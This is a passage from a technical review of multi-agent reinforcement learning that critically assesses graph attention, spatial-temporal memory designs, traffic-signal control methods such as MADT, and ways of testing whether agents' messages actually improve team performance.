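| QMIX, no messages | 38.6% ± 25 | 2.19 ± 0.37 |
| GACG | 48.8% ± 33 | 1.63 ± 1.79 |
| Message compression only | 75.5% ± 8 | 1.43 ± 1.85 |
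| Link penalty only | 50.2% ± 18 | 1.87 ± 0.84 |
| Both, same σ₀ for all links | 54.2% ± 38 | 1.72 ± 1.36 |
| Both, σ₀ by group (HIBCG) | 81.4% ± 6 | 2.74 ± 0.43 |

Duan and colleagues conclude that treating groups differently is the main source of the gains on mixed teams. The last two rows support this, as does a test on MMM2 in which swapping the two values of σ₀ lowered the win rate to 51.1 per cent. On 25m, where all the units are Marines, HIBCG won 97.2 per cent of battles and the version with a single σ₀ won 96.5 per cent, as expected if groups matter only when roles differ. But on MMM2, a version that compressed messages without any link penalty already won 75.5 per cent, and HIBCG's lead over that version is smaller than the spread between its runs. Much of the group-specific penalty's benefit may come from avoiding the damage that a uniform penalty does.

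The paper also proves that optimally chosen group-specific values of σ₀ give a bound on the information in the graph at least as tight as a single value does. This guarantee applies to the penalty, not to how often the team wins, and the experiments use fixed values.

In larger battles on MAgent, with 100 agents, HIBCG's average return was 0.83 and QMIX's was −0.22. But on MAgent and SMACv2, the compressed messages stopped carrying information early in training, and removing them from the trained team left its scores unchanged to two decimal places. Duan and colleagues argue that agents' own observations gave them enough information on these tasks, and that the learned graph still provided the advantage. However, HIBCG's graph can influence an agent's action only through the messages, so if removing them changes nothing, the graph can't be helping at run time either. Its benefit must come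 from training, perhaps because the extra losses and random noise lead to better Q-networks. On MMM2 the messages stayed active, so communication may have contributed there.

HIBCG also depends on a proxy, because the part that builds the graph needs every agent's observation at each step. Duan and colleagues describe an alternative that keeps one fixed graph after training, but all their main results use the proxy.

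### What attention cannot do

As in TarMAC, softmax weights always add up to 1, even if no neighbour has anything relevant to report. If three neighbours all have scores of −5, each gets a weight of 1/3, the same as if their scores were all +5. An agent with a single neighbour and no link to itself gives that neighbour a weight of 1, whatever the neighbour sends. GA-Comm and MAGIC can reduce this problem by cutting useless links before the softmax.

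Averaging also loses the number of senders. If the average leaves out the agent's own features, one neighbour reporting an enemy produces the same result as three sending the identical report. If it includes them with an equal score, their share falls from 1/2 with one neighbour to 1/4 with three. This gives the agent a hint about the number of senders, but it still can't easily tell more reports from stronger ones. Adding the messages instead would preserve the count.

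Even a network that sums neighbours' messages can't distinguish some graphs. Suppose six agents have identical features and each can reach two others. They might form one ring of six or two separate triangles. In both cases, every agent hears from two neighbours with the same features as its own, so each layer produces the same output for all six agents. They therefore can't tell whether the team has split in two, however many rounds of messages they exchange. Distinct identity numbers, positions or observations would break this symmetry.

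Repeated rounds can also blur the agents' features together. Suppose three agents stand in a line and hold the values 12, 0 and 0, and in each round every agent averages its own value with those of its direct neighbours:

| Round | Left | Middle | Right | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.33 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.17 | 3.44 | 2.67 | 1.5 |

All three values approach 3.43, making it harder to tell which agent had the information. Attention can slow this by giving more weight to an agent's own features, but a weighted average always lies within the range of its inputs, so only the transformations between rounds can spread the values out again.

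Designers often protect against blurring by also giving the policy an unblurred input. DGN keeps the features from both rounds, and MAGIC and DG-MAPPO add the agent's own memory or observation. Some blurring may be desirable if the goal is a shared picture of the world, and DG-MAPPO's consensus loss encourages it. In Shaik and colleagues' tests with six and ten agents, using as many rounds as there were agents did no harm.

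### Do the weights show who influenced a decision?

A neighbour's contribution depends on its features as well as its attention weight, so the weights alone don't show which teammates mattered, although researchers often read them that way. In the example with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and features of 3, 0 and 10, the third neighbour supplies almost a third of the total despite having the smallest weight, while the second supplies nothing because its feature is 0.

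In *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025) tested whether three methods could identify the links that influence an agent's policy. AttentionExplainer presents the attention weights as the explanation. GraphMask searches for the smallest set of links that keeps the output nearly unchanged. GNNExplainer gives each link a strength between 0 and 1, chosen so that the weighted graph reveals as much as possible about the original output.

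The tests used teams of three, four and five agents in three tasks. In the first, agents had to reach their own goals without colliding, though they could not sense one another. In the second, they had to pass through a narrow gap in a wall and return to formation. In the third, at least two agents had to meet at a landmark that each could detect only from nearby. All the policies had a single GATv2 layer, and every agent could receive messages from every other agent.

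A good explanation S of a graph G should be necessary, so that removing its links changes the policy's output F a lot, and sufficient, so that keeping only its links changes the output little. Kailas and colleagues combine the two in one score:

|F(G) − F(G without S)| − |F(G) − F(S)|

With ordinary training, GNNExplainer generally scored highest, followed by attention weights and then GraphMask. The researchers then retrained the policies with a penalty λH(α) on the entropy of the attention weights, which encourages each agent to concentrate on a few neighbours. Attention weights then gave the best explanations in all three tasks. This is plausible because when nearly all the weight is on one link, keeping that link preserves almost everything the agent receives. The advantage of attention weights over GNNExplainer shrank when the researchers moved trained policies to larger teams.

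Their theoretical argument for the penalty is weaker. They use Σ|2αᵢⱼ − 1| to measure how far an explanation differs from the links it leaves out, and argue that lower entropy increases this distance. But with three neighbours, weights of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (1/2, 1/2, 0) both give a distance of 1, even though the second set has lower entropy. The distance grows only once a single weight exceeds 1/2.

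Kailas and colleagues report that the penalty reduced task performance little or not at all. Average results were mostly similar, but some measures moved in opposite directions. With four agents in the passage task, the share of agents reaching their goals rose from 69 to 100 per cent, while the share of episodes without collisions between agents fell from 58 to 32 per cent.

The scores measure how much the policy's immediate output depends on certain links. They don't show whether a teammate's information improved the decision, and the researchers had no independent record of who had influenced whom. A task such as Speaker-Listener with several speakers, only one of whom knows the target, would allow a direct check.

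The tests also leave out policies with several rounds of communication, where the weights are harder to interpret. If agent B gives A a weight of 0.8 in the first round, and C gives B a weight of 0.5 in the second, then 40 per cent of what C receives in the second round comes from A through B, but C's own weights show only the 0.5 given to B.

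## Combining attention across agents with memory over time

Graph attention combines what agents report at one moment, but the right response to a report can depend on what came before it. For example, knowing only that a teammate is at position 5 on a line doesn't tell an agent which way the teammate is going. If the teammate was at 3 and then at 4, it is probably heading for 6, and an agent that knows this can go elsewhere.

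History also matters when an action takes effect somewhere else after a delay. Suppose two traffic lights stand 400 metres apart. The western light turns green and releases twelve cars, which need about 29 seconds to reach the eastern light at 50 km/h. Twenty seconds later, the western queue is short and the cars haven't yet reached the eastern light's sensors, so a snapshot of both lights doesn't show that twelve cars will arrive in nine seconds. The cars do appear in a record of the western light's queue over the last half-minute.

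### Three ways to join space and time

Spatial-temporal models combine information across agents with information over time. The spatial part is attention across agents at one moment. The temporal part processes each agent's history, usually with a recurrent network or with a transformer, which keeps a window of past steps and computes an attention weight for each.

Let xⱼ(t) be agent j's features at time t, and let M be the temporal part. Designers can join the two parts in three ways:

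- **Time first.** Each agent summarises its own history as uⱼ(t) = M(xⱼ(1), …, xⱼ(t)), and attention then combines the summaries: zᵢ(t) = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W uⱼ(t).
- **Space first.** Attention combines the agents' features at every step, sᵢ(t) = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ(t) W xⱼ(t), and each agent then processes the history of the results: zᵢ(t) = M(sᵢ(1), …, sᵢ(t)).
- **Fused.** One attention layer covers every agent j at every past step τ: zᵢ(t) = Σ αᵢⱼ(τ) W [xⱼ(τ) ‖ φ(t − τ)], where φ encodes how old each entry is.

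If the memory layer comes before attention across agents, a teammate at position 5 can tell a new neighbour "at 5, moving right" in a single message. If attention across agents comes first, the neighbour must receive several positions before it can infer the movement, but it can remember a report after the sender has moved out of range. A fused layer, which attends over agents and time steps together, can do both but needs more computation. With ten agents and 20 steps, it weights 200 entries for each agent, while separate layers weight 10 and 20.

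If a team with both memory and attention to neighbours beats a team with neither, the gain could come from either part or from both. Separating their effects requires four teams: one with neither, one with only memory, one with only attention and one with both. Sukhbaatar and colleagues' Traffic Junction results allow this comparison, though their model used a plain average instead of attention. Long memory helped far less when cars could already communicate. It more than halved the silent team's failure rate but lowered the communicating team's by less than one percentage point.

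### Building the graph from past behaviour

Duan, Lu and Xuan (2024), in *Group-Aware Coordination Graph for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use history to sort agents into groups. They assume that agents with similar recent observations are in similar situations and should behave alike. Their method, GACG, does the following at each time step:

1. An attention network computes an average link strength μᵢⱼ for each pair of agents from their current observations.
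2. A group divider sorts the agents by their observations over the last k steps.
3. The method draws all the link strengths from a joint normal distribution. The averages come from step 1 and the covariances from the groups.
4. Graph convolution passes the agents' features along the links. Each agent's Q-network takes in the result together with the agent's own history.

Duan and colleagues want links within a group to vary together and links in different groups to vary independently, but their formula gives two links a covariance of 1 whenever each link joins members of a single group, even if the links are in different groups. With groups {A, B} and {C, D}, the A–B and C–D links receive the same random shift, and links between the groups receive none. The links' averages depend only on current observations, so past behaviour affects the graph only through this shift.

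Dividing the agents into groups requires everyone's recent observations, so GACG needs a proxy at run time. Two parts exist only in training: QMIX's mixing network and a loss meant to make agents act alike within groups and differently between them. (As printed, the loss divides the distance between groups by the distance within them, so minimising it would have the opposite effect.)

On two StarCraft maps, GACG performed best when the group divider used ten steps of history, and worse when it used one or twenty. The groups also enter the training loss, so this result doesn't show that the graph benefits from memory. Every version also kept the agents' own histories as an input, so the test compares ways of grouping agents rather than teams with and without memory.

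LTS-CG, another 2024 method by the same researchers, makes the links depend on history. In *TIGER-MARL*, Gupta, Twardecka and colleagues (2025) say that it learns link probabilities from past trajectories and uses them to infer a sparse graph. An agent can't work out the link between two teammates from its own history alone, so agents that use such a graph to act must share their histories at run time.

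### Linking agents to past states

Gupta and colleagues' own method, TIGER, adds past states directly to the graph. At each step, it scores the links between all the agents with graph attention and keeps the strongest half. It then links each agent to its own state one step earlier and to the earlier states of its current neighbours. A fused attention layer combines these, and the agent uses the result to compute its Q-values. The short history keeps the graph manageable. In Tag, a chase that lasts up to 100 steps, linking agents to all their teammates' past states would create about 772,000 links over an episode.

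The paper describes execution as decentralised, but an agent's input depends on its teammates' current and past features, which have to reach the agent, or a proxy, before it acts. Choosing the strongest half of all links also requires information about the whole team. Only the mixing network and its access to the true state are removed after training.

Gupta and colleagues improved both QMIX and DICG by adding TIGER. They then removed TIGER's parts one at a time in Gather, a task where five agents must meet at one of three goals and only agents near the best goal know that it is the best. Removing the neighbours' past states lowered the win rate of both versions, while removing an agent's own past states lowered it only for the version based on QMIX.

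These tests remove the past but keep the current neighbours, so they come close to isolating the value of history. However, each agent also has a recurrent network that summarises what it has observed, so the tests measure what one more explicit step of history adds to that memory, not how a team without memory would perform. In Tag, where ten agents chase three faster opponents, removing either kind of past state did not clearly hurt performance. Longer histories helped slightly, but Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that definite conclusions are hard to draw from this task.

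### Keeping track of moving targets

In persistent monitoring, agents must keep revisiting moving targets to maintain current information about them. *COMPASS* (Zhang, Wang and Sartoretti, 2025) applies attention to places on a map instead of directly to teammates. In the standard test, three agents track eight targets on a map of 200 points, and each agent has 30 moves.

For each target, a statistical model called a Gaussian process uses past detections to estimate where the target is and how uncertain that estimate is. Each point on the map stores a short history of these estimates and of whether an agent was there. COMPASS first summarises each point's history with a transformer, then uses another layer to apply attention across all the points. Each agent uses the results to choose which neighbouring point to visit next.

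At run time, agents exchange updates to their beliefs about the targets, and they need one another's positions to mark which points are occupied. A central critic that combines all the agents' features is used only in training. With the standard settings, COMPASS left an average uncertainty of 0.45, compared with 0.55 for agents using an earlier attention method, STAMP, without communicating.

| Version of COMPASS | Average uncertainty | Visits per target |
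|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.45 | 16.5 |
| Without teammates' positions | 0.53 | 14.6 |
| Spatial attention replaced by averaging | 0.57 | 12.1 |
| Temporal attention replaced by averaging | 0.56 | 13.7 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that both kinds of attention are indispensable and that spatial attention contributes more. The last row shows that weighting past steps works better than averaging them, which is plausible because an average loses the order in which a target visited places. But the experiment can't show how much memory itself contributes, because the averaged version still uses past steps and the Gaussian processes still retain earlier detections. The first change in the table is the most informative about teammates because it removes information about them instead of changing how the network processes it.

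### Learning from recorded battles

*STAIRS-Former* (Jeon, Cho and Sung, 2026) introduces a model that learns from recordings of several tasks and then has to play new ones, such as StarCraft battles with different numbers of units. Each agent splits its observation into tokens, which are separate vectors for itself, each teammate and each enemy. It adds two history tokens. One changes at every step, and the other only every few steps, so that it can retain older information. A transformer applies attention to all the tokens together and outputs the agent's Q-values.

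Agents send no messages at run time. "Attention across agents" here means that each agent attends to what it can see of its teammates, without access to their private information. A mixing network that uses the true state is present only during training. Training also randomly drops some tokens so that the agents get used to teams of different sizes, and penalises actions that are unlikely given the recordings.

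Jeon and colleagues compared four teams: one with both the temporal and spatial parts, one with only the temporal part, one with only the spatial part, and one with neither. The table shows their average win rates over three sets of StarCraft tasks.

| Version | Tasks in the training data | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.9% | 64.0% |
| Without the temporal part | 76.2% | 60.6% |
| Without the spatial part | 72.4% | 60.2% |
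| Without either | 69.0% | 58.7% |

On familiar tasks, the spatial part mattered more. On new tasks, removing either part lowered performance by about the same amount, between 3 and 4 percentage points. Their contributions overlapped on new tasks, because once the spatial part was gone, removing the temporal part lowered performance by only another 1.5 points.

Of the studies of new designs here, this one separates the spatial and temporal parts most cleanly, although it compares stronger and weaker versions of each. The spatial part is extra processing on top of ordinary attention. The temporal part is the slowly changing memory and separate network layers for the history tokens, so the version without it probably still has some memory. The agents don't communicate, so the results give no evidence about the value of messages.

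*HySTAR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is unusually clear that its agents must communicate at run time, because each agent's policy depends on the last ten observations of every agent. The encoder applies attention along each agent's history and then across agents. In the larger of two Traffic Junction tests, HySTAR and MAGIC both succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time, but HySTAR took 558 training epochs and MAGIC took 819. The main ablation keeps the encoder fixed and changes how the critic divides credit for the team's reward, so it can't show whether memory or attention to teammates helped the agents act.

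### Traffic lights that share information

Traffic control suits these methods because the road network supplies the graph and each light affects its neighbours after a delay. Each intersection is an agent, its actions are the available phases (sets of movements that get a green light), and the reward falls as cars wait.

Learned messages can help even without a new way of modelling time. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Representational Communication for Large-Scale Traffic Signal Control*, Bokade, Jin and Amato (2023) let each traffic light send up to five numbers to each neighbour and learn which of the five to include. On a simulated grid of 16 intersections, the average queue was 7.8 cars, compared with 29.6 for QMIX without messages and 22.2 for DIAL, where lights always sent full messages. On a model of Pasubio, a district of Bologna with seven lights, the average queue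 was 14.7 cars, compared with 35.7 for QMIX and 35.1 for DIAL.

Bokade and colleagues also changed what the traffic lights sent after training. In Pasubio, forcing the lights to send everything worked worse than stopping them from sending anything. This is consistent with the argument that surplus messages do harm, but the receivers had learned from filtered messages, so the full messages may also have done worse because they were unfamiliar. These comparisons vary communication but keep the agents' memory of their own observations, so they measure the effect of messages, not memory.

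The traffic method CoLight (2019) applies graph attention to neighbouring intersections but doesn't process a sequence of past steps. DTLight (2023) processes each intersection's history with a decision transformer and adds discounted information about its neighbours. MADT, presented in *Spatiotemporal Decision Transformer for Multi-Agent Traffic Coordination* (Su, Sun and Deng, 2026), combines graph attention with a decision transformer.

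A decision transformer learns to predict the action that followed in recorded data, given the recent history and the total reward still to come, called the return-to-go. At run time, the designer supplies a desired return in its place. For one intersection with four incoming lanes, MADT works as follows every five seconds:

1. The intersection collects 17 numbers. For each lane, these are the queue length, the average waiting time and the number of vehicles. The other five encode the current phase and the time since it last changed.
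2. A network encodes these numbers, and two graph attention layers combine the result with information from adjacent intersections.
3. A transformer processes the last 20 steps, or 100 seconds. Each step contributes the return-to-go, the combined features and the chosen actions.
4. An output layer gives a probability for each of the four phases, and the light switches to the chosen one.
5. The system subtracts the reward it has just received from the target: R̂(t + 1) = R̂(t) − r(t). If the target was −900 and the reward is −5, the new target is −895.

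MADT is therefore a space-first design. In the example with twelve cars, the eastern light's history would include the western light's long queue and the moment that queue began to shrink.

### What MADT needs when it runs

In its main form, MADT sends every intersection's data to a central controller, which returns the actions. Su and colleagues report that travel times rise by about 3 per cent if intersections communicate only with their neighbours, and that MADT loses its advantage over independent control if they don't communicate at all. The neighbour-only form still needs some central information, because the reward in step 5 is the negative waiting time averaged over the whole network.

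MADT learns by predicting recorded actions and, unlike the other new designs, has no critic or mixing network to discard after training. Its training data is 1,000 simulated hours of traffic for each road network, recorded while a hand-written rule called MaxPressure controlled the lights. MaxPressure gives green to the movement with the greatest difference between the queues before and after the junction.

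The table shows average travel times in seconds, over five training runs for the learned methods. IndependentDT is a decision transformer that doesn't coordinate intersections.

| Method | 3 × 3 grid | 4 × 4 grid | Atlanta | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxPressure | 385.6 | 445.2 | 534.8 | 478.2 |
| IndependentDT | 356.2 | 415.4 | 492.7 | 438.6 |
| CoLight | 348.9 | 402.3 | 478.5 | 425.3 |
| MADT | 328.5 | 378.4 | 452.1 | 402.7 |

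MADT's travel times were 5.3 to 5.9 per cent shorter than CoLight's. On the 4 × 4 grid, the lead grew from 4.5 per cent in light traffic to 8.1 per cent in heavy traffic, when coordination should matter more. About half the lead on the smaller grid would disappear if MADT's intersections communicated only with neighbours. Unlike MADT, CoLight trains by trial and error in the simulator, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of history.

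Su and colleagues also state that MADT outperforms DTLight, but they didn't test DTLight. The closest method they tested, IndependentDT, lacks the information about neighbours that DTLight uses, so MADT's lead of 8 to 9 per cent over IndependentDT doesn't show that it outperforms DTLight.

The size of the improvement over MaxPressure is hard to explain. A decision transformer can surpass its training data by copying the better of several recorded choices, but MaxPressure always makes the same choice in the same situation. An accurate copy should therefore perform about as well as MaxPressure, yet MADT cut travel times by almost 15 per cent on the smaller grid. When half the recordings came from random actions, which provide alternatives, travel times were longer, at 352.1 seconds.

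Su and colleagues' account of how MADT coordinates the traffic lights also contains an error. They report that neighbouring lights 400 metres apart turned green 8 to 12 seconds after one another, creating "green waves" for cars travelling at 33 to 50 km/h. A car would have to travel at 33 to 50 metres per second, or 120 to 180 km/h, to cover 400 metres in that time.

### Separating neighbours, targets and history

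On the 3 × 3 grid, removing graph attention raised the average travel time from 328.5 to 356.1 seconds, or 8.4 per cent. Removing the return-to-go raised it to 345.6 seconds, or 5.2 per cent. Removing both added 43.9 seconds, slightly less than the 44.7-second sum of the separate increases, so the two parts seem to help almost independently. Su and colleagues, however, describe the combined effect as greater than the sum.

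Neither change removes memory, but another test shortened it while leaving graph attention in place:

| History | Travel time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 5 steps (25 seconds) | 358.2 |
| 10 steps (50 seconds) | 342.1 |
| 20 steps (100 seconds) | 328.5 |
| 40 steps (200 seconds) | 328.1 |

This pattern makes sense because a car needs about 29 seconds to reach the next light. A history of 25 seconds is too short to cover the whole trip, while 50 seconds covers the trip and some of the queue's movement before it. Extending the history beyond 100 seconds made almost no difference.

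With attention but only five steps of history, MADT took 358.2 seconds, about the same as with the full history and no attention. A longer history and attention to neighbours were therefore about equally useful on this grid. Su and colleagues didn't test a short history without attention, so it is unclear whether the two benefits overlap, as those of memory and messages did in Traffic Junction.

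## Testing whether the gain comes from communication

A team with messages can beat a team without them because its agents know more when they act, or because it has a larger network, a longer memory or better training. Researchers mostly use two measurements to separate these explanations. The communication gain is the return of a team trained with messages minus the return of an equally well trained team that never had any. A message ablation blanks or scrambles the messages of a single trained team and measures how far its return falls.

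### Two measurements that can disagree

In the coin game, only the sender sees the coin. The trained pair earns 10 with messages, but only 5 if the messages are removed after training or if the pair is trained without them. The gain from communication is therefore 5 by both measurements.

The matching game, where any matching pair of answers earns 10, gives a different result. A pair trained with messages might learn a routine in which the first player picks a side at random and announces it, and the second player repeats it. Blanking the announcement would cut the return from 10 to 5, because the second player would no longer know which side to name. But a pair trained without messages would have settled on always naming heads and would also earn 10, so the channel did not increase the first pair's return, even though that pair now depends on it.

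Messages may help a pair find a convention early in training, after which the players stop listening. If the pair trained without messages never finds a convention, the channel seems to produce a gain of 5, even though blanking it after training changes nothing.

| Case | With messages | Messages blanked | Trained without messages | Fall in ablation | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
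| Matching game, announced side | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Matching game, messages helped only in training | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The measured gain in the last row would vanish if the silent pair were better trained. A small drop in performance when messages are ablated therefore casts doubt on a large measured gain, but a large drop doesn't prove that there is one. The drop was small for the one-bit messages that Hill and colleagues blanked, which cast doubt on the gain measured there.

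In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) point out another weakness of ablation. Replacing messages with zeros can disrupt a receiver that never received zeros in training, even if the original messages were useless. This may have happened with NDQ. Substituting real messages from a different episode can reduce the problem, because they resemble those seen in training but are unrelated to the current situation. But the pair in the second row would still drop to 5. To measure improvement, Lowe and colleagues recommend training each method from scratch with and without communication.

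### What a fair comparison holds equal

The silent team should have a network of the same size, which is easy to arrange by keeping the message inputs and feeding them a constant from the start of training. Yuan and colleagues ran a similar check when they enlarged QMIX to match MAIC. Both teams should also have the same memory, since an agent that remembers what it saw may not need to be told. They should have the same extra training losses too, because Toquebiau and colleagues' agents improved by learning a language even when they sent no messages.

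Tuning matters because designers usually give a new method more attention than the baseline. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) tuned every learning algorithm separately for each task. They trained each version with ten random seeds and compared the versions in pairs that shared a seed.

Ten seeds is more than many studies use. Tessera and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and gives the probability of a result at least this lopsided if neither version were better. When all n differences favour the same version, the one-sided p-value is 1/2ⁿ. With three seeds it can't go below 0.125, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Reaching that threshold takes at least five seeds, and with ten the result can be significant even if a few runs favour the other version.

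A further baseline should see everything. If M is the return with messages, S the return in silence and F the return of a fully informed team, then

(M − S) / (F − S)

is the share of the missing information's value that the messages recover. In the six-step Mars task that Al-Husseini and colleagues solved exactly, contact at the drill sites recovered 99 per cent. With learning agents the fraction is less reliable, because F depends on how well the agents cope with a larger input. On SMACv2, agents that shared all their observations did far worse than silent ones, which would make the denominator negative. The fully informed team needs as much tuning as the others, and a network that can pick out what matters.

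### Signalling without listening

Researchers often cite a correlation between messages and behaviour as evidence that agents communicate. Lowe and colleagues built a case in which this correlation exists but the messages have no effect.

Two agents play a matrix game. Each has a table that gives its reward for every pair of actions, and both can see both tables. One agent sends a symbol, the other replies with a symbol, and then they act at the same time. The tables have 2, 4 or 8 actions per player, with 4, 6 or 10 symbols. The agents have separate rewards, so they aren't strictly a team, though their interests partly overlap.

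When the tables stayed the same in every round, no communication developed, and agents with some common interest settled on a single action. Lowe and colleagues then drew new random tables for each round, which made the other agent harder to predict. Now the messages became informative. The researchers measured this with speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

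SC = Σ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

With two actions, speaker consistency (SC) was about 0.2 out of a possible 0.69, compared with 0.001 for random messages. Plots of the learned policies showed that one agent's messages clearly indicated its next action.

To test whether agents used the messages they received, Lowe and colleagues trained new agents and replaced their messages with random symbols before delivery. These agents' messages were just as informative as those of agents whose messages were delivered unchanged, even though they had nothing to gain from sending informative messages.

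| How the agents trained | SC, 2 actions | SC, 4 actions | SC, 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Messages scrambled before delivery | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output never trained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Rewards didn't suffer either. With two actions they averaged 1.43 normally and 1.42 with scrambled messages, and the larger games showed equally small differences.

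The last two rows of the table explain the correlation. An agent's messages and actions came from the same hidden layers, which must distinguish situations that call for different actions if the agent is to choose well. Any output attached to those layers, even one with random weights, will therefore tend to give different symbols for different actions. When messages and actions came from separate networks, the correlation almost disappeared. The receivers ignored the symbols because they didn't need them. A classifier trained to predict the other agent's action did about as well from the payoff tables alone as from the payoff tables and the message. The same pattern appeared in a repeated version of the game, where agents remembered the last five rounds and learned with a different algorithm.

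Lowe and colleagues therefore separate positive signalling from positive listening. Their agents signalled but hardly listened, and most measures in use at the time detected only signalling. Eccles and colleagues' training losses encourage both properties.

It is hard to measure whether an agent uses the messages it receives. One measure, instantaneous coordination, is the mutual information between one agent's message and the other's action, computed over many episodes. In the two-bit game of Foerster and colleagues, the receiver must combine the sender's bit with its own, so each message leads to each action half the time. The measure is therefore zero, even though the team needs the message.

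Lowe and colleagues' alternative, the causal influence of communication (CIC), holds the situation o fixed and varies the message:

CIC = E Σₘ Σₐ p(m) π(a | o, m) log [ π(a | o, m) / Σₘ′ p(m′) π(a | o, m′) ]

The average E is over situations. In the two-bit game this gives log 2, the largest value possible with two actions. In the matrix games, the message had practically no effect on the receiver in 89 per cent of rounds with two actions and 99.9 per cent with eight. (The CIC scores in the paper bottom out at the logarithm of the number of symbols instead of at zero, so the researchers counted how often a score came within 2 per cent of that floor.)

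This version of CIC measures a message's effect only on the receiver's next action, so it misses a message whose effect appears ten steps later. It also doesn't measure whether the receiver's response was good, which only a comparison of returns can show.

### Battles that a team can win without looking

The choice of task limits what any of these measurements can find. *SMACv2* tested the original StarCraft maps by training agents whose only inputs were their own identity and the current time step. Training could still use the full state. Such an open-loop policy can't react to anything, so it amounts to a fixed script for each unit.

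On several easier maps, the scripted MAPPO teams won as often as teams that could see. QMIX's scripts did well on some maps where MAPPO's failed, including MMM2. There were only four maps where neither algorithm found a good script: 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 5m_vs_6m.

Scripts work because each battle on a given map starts with the same units in the same places, and the game adds little randomness afterwards. If nothing unexpected happens, a team needs only one good sequence of moves. The researchers confirmed this by predicting QMIX's team value from the time step alone, with every feature of the state and observations hidden. On all the maps they tested except 5m_vs_6m, the error averaged less than 12 per cent of the mean value.

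These results weaken the evidence from such maps. MAIC kept winning on MMM2 after losing 90 per cent of its messages, which is less surprising on a map where a team can do well without observations. On the four harder maps, agents do need observations but may not need to communicate. Units start close together and see further than they can shoot, so teammates already have most of the same relevant information.

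The new benchmark, SMACv2, draws each team's unit types at random and varies the starting positions, so that the two sides mirror each other in some battles and the enemy surrounds the team in others. Units also have their true sight and attack ranges instead of sharing the same ranges. After these changes, the open-loop policy failed on every map.

Random starts force agents to use their own observations but don't necessarily make them need their teammates'. The researchers therefore added a harder variant, the extended partial observability challenge. In this variant, the first unit to spot an enemy can see it normally for the rest of the battle. Each teammate gets one random draw, and with probability 1 − p that enemy stays invisible to it even at close range. With p = 1, teams of six came close to beating five enemies consistently in some settings. They struggled to reach even modest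 win rates with p = 0 and did hardly better with p = 0.5.

The gap between p = 1 and p = 0 estimates how much the hidden sightings would help, which makes this variant a better test for messages than the standard maps. The agents had no communication channel, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap messages could close. It also shows how easily hidden information can leak. StarCraft agents normally receive a list of the attacks available to them, which reveals the enemies within range. The gap was small when agents had this list, so the researchers had to remove the list.

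### An audit of 37 tasks

Tessera and colleagues extended this kind of check to 37 tasks from seven groups. They trained IPPO and MAPPO agents, with and without memory, and applied six diagnostics to the results. Most of the diagnostics use conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), which measures how much X helps predict Y once Z is known. Below, Oᵢ is agent i's current observation, Aᵢ its current action and τᵢ its history before the current step.

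1. **Memory gap:** the return of agents with memory minus the return of agents without it.
2. **History–action relevance:** I(τᵢ; Aᵢ | Oᵢ), or how far an agent's past affects its action beyond what it sees now.
3. **Observation–action relevance:** I(Oᵢ; Aᵢ), or how far its action follows from what it sees now.
4. **Private information flow:** PIF(i→j) = I(τᵢ, Oᵢ; Aⱼ | τⱼ, Oⱼ), or how much agent i's information helps to predict j's action beyond j's own information.
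5. **Action–action coupling:** I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ | Oᵢ, Oⱼ), or how far two agents' simultaneous actions go together beyond what their observations explain.
6. **Directed action information:** DAI(i→j) = (1/T) Σₜ I(τᵢ; Aⱼ | τⱼ), or how much i's past helps to predict j's next action beyond j's own past, averaged over an episode of T steps.

Tessera and colleagues divide the last three, and the two relevance measures, by the uncertainty to be explained, so they range from 0 to 1. Suppose a leader moves left or right at random and a follower copies each move one step later. The follower's own past doesn't reveal the leader's latest move, but the leader's past does, so DAI is 1. PIF is 0 because the follower can see that move in its current observation.

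To test whether a value was more than noise, the researchers shuffled each agent's actions within every episode and recomputed the value. The table gives the number of tasks that passed. To pass for memory, a task had to show both a significant gain in return and some dependence on history.

| Group | Memory helps | Private information flow | Simultaneous coupling | Directed influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
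| MPE (particle tasks) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original StarCraft-style maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax (robots with one agent per group of joints) | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi (a card game) | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked (cooks in a shared kitchen) | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
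| Overcooked V2, with hidden information | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

Agents with memory used their history in all 37 tasks, but doing so raised their return in only 16 (43 per cent). Only the particle tasks met every criterion in every case. Tessera and colleagues conclude that success on popular benchmarks often doesn't require the reasoning that the Dec-POMDP model is meant to capture.

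The 43 per cent figure depends heavily on which tasks are counted. Sixteen of the 21 tasks where memory didn't help are Overcooked layouts, and in the five original layouts the agents can see everything. Without those 16 layouts, memory helped in 16 of 21 tasks. Memory can also fail to help because the algorithm uses it poorly, which Tessera and colleagues say happened in Hanabi, where players can't see their own cards. In one Overcooked layout, agents with memory earned 220 points less than those without.

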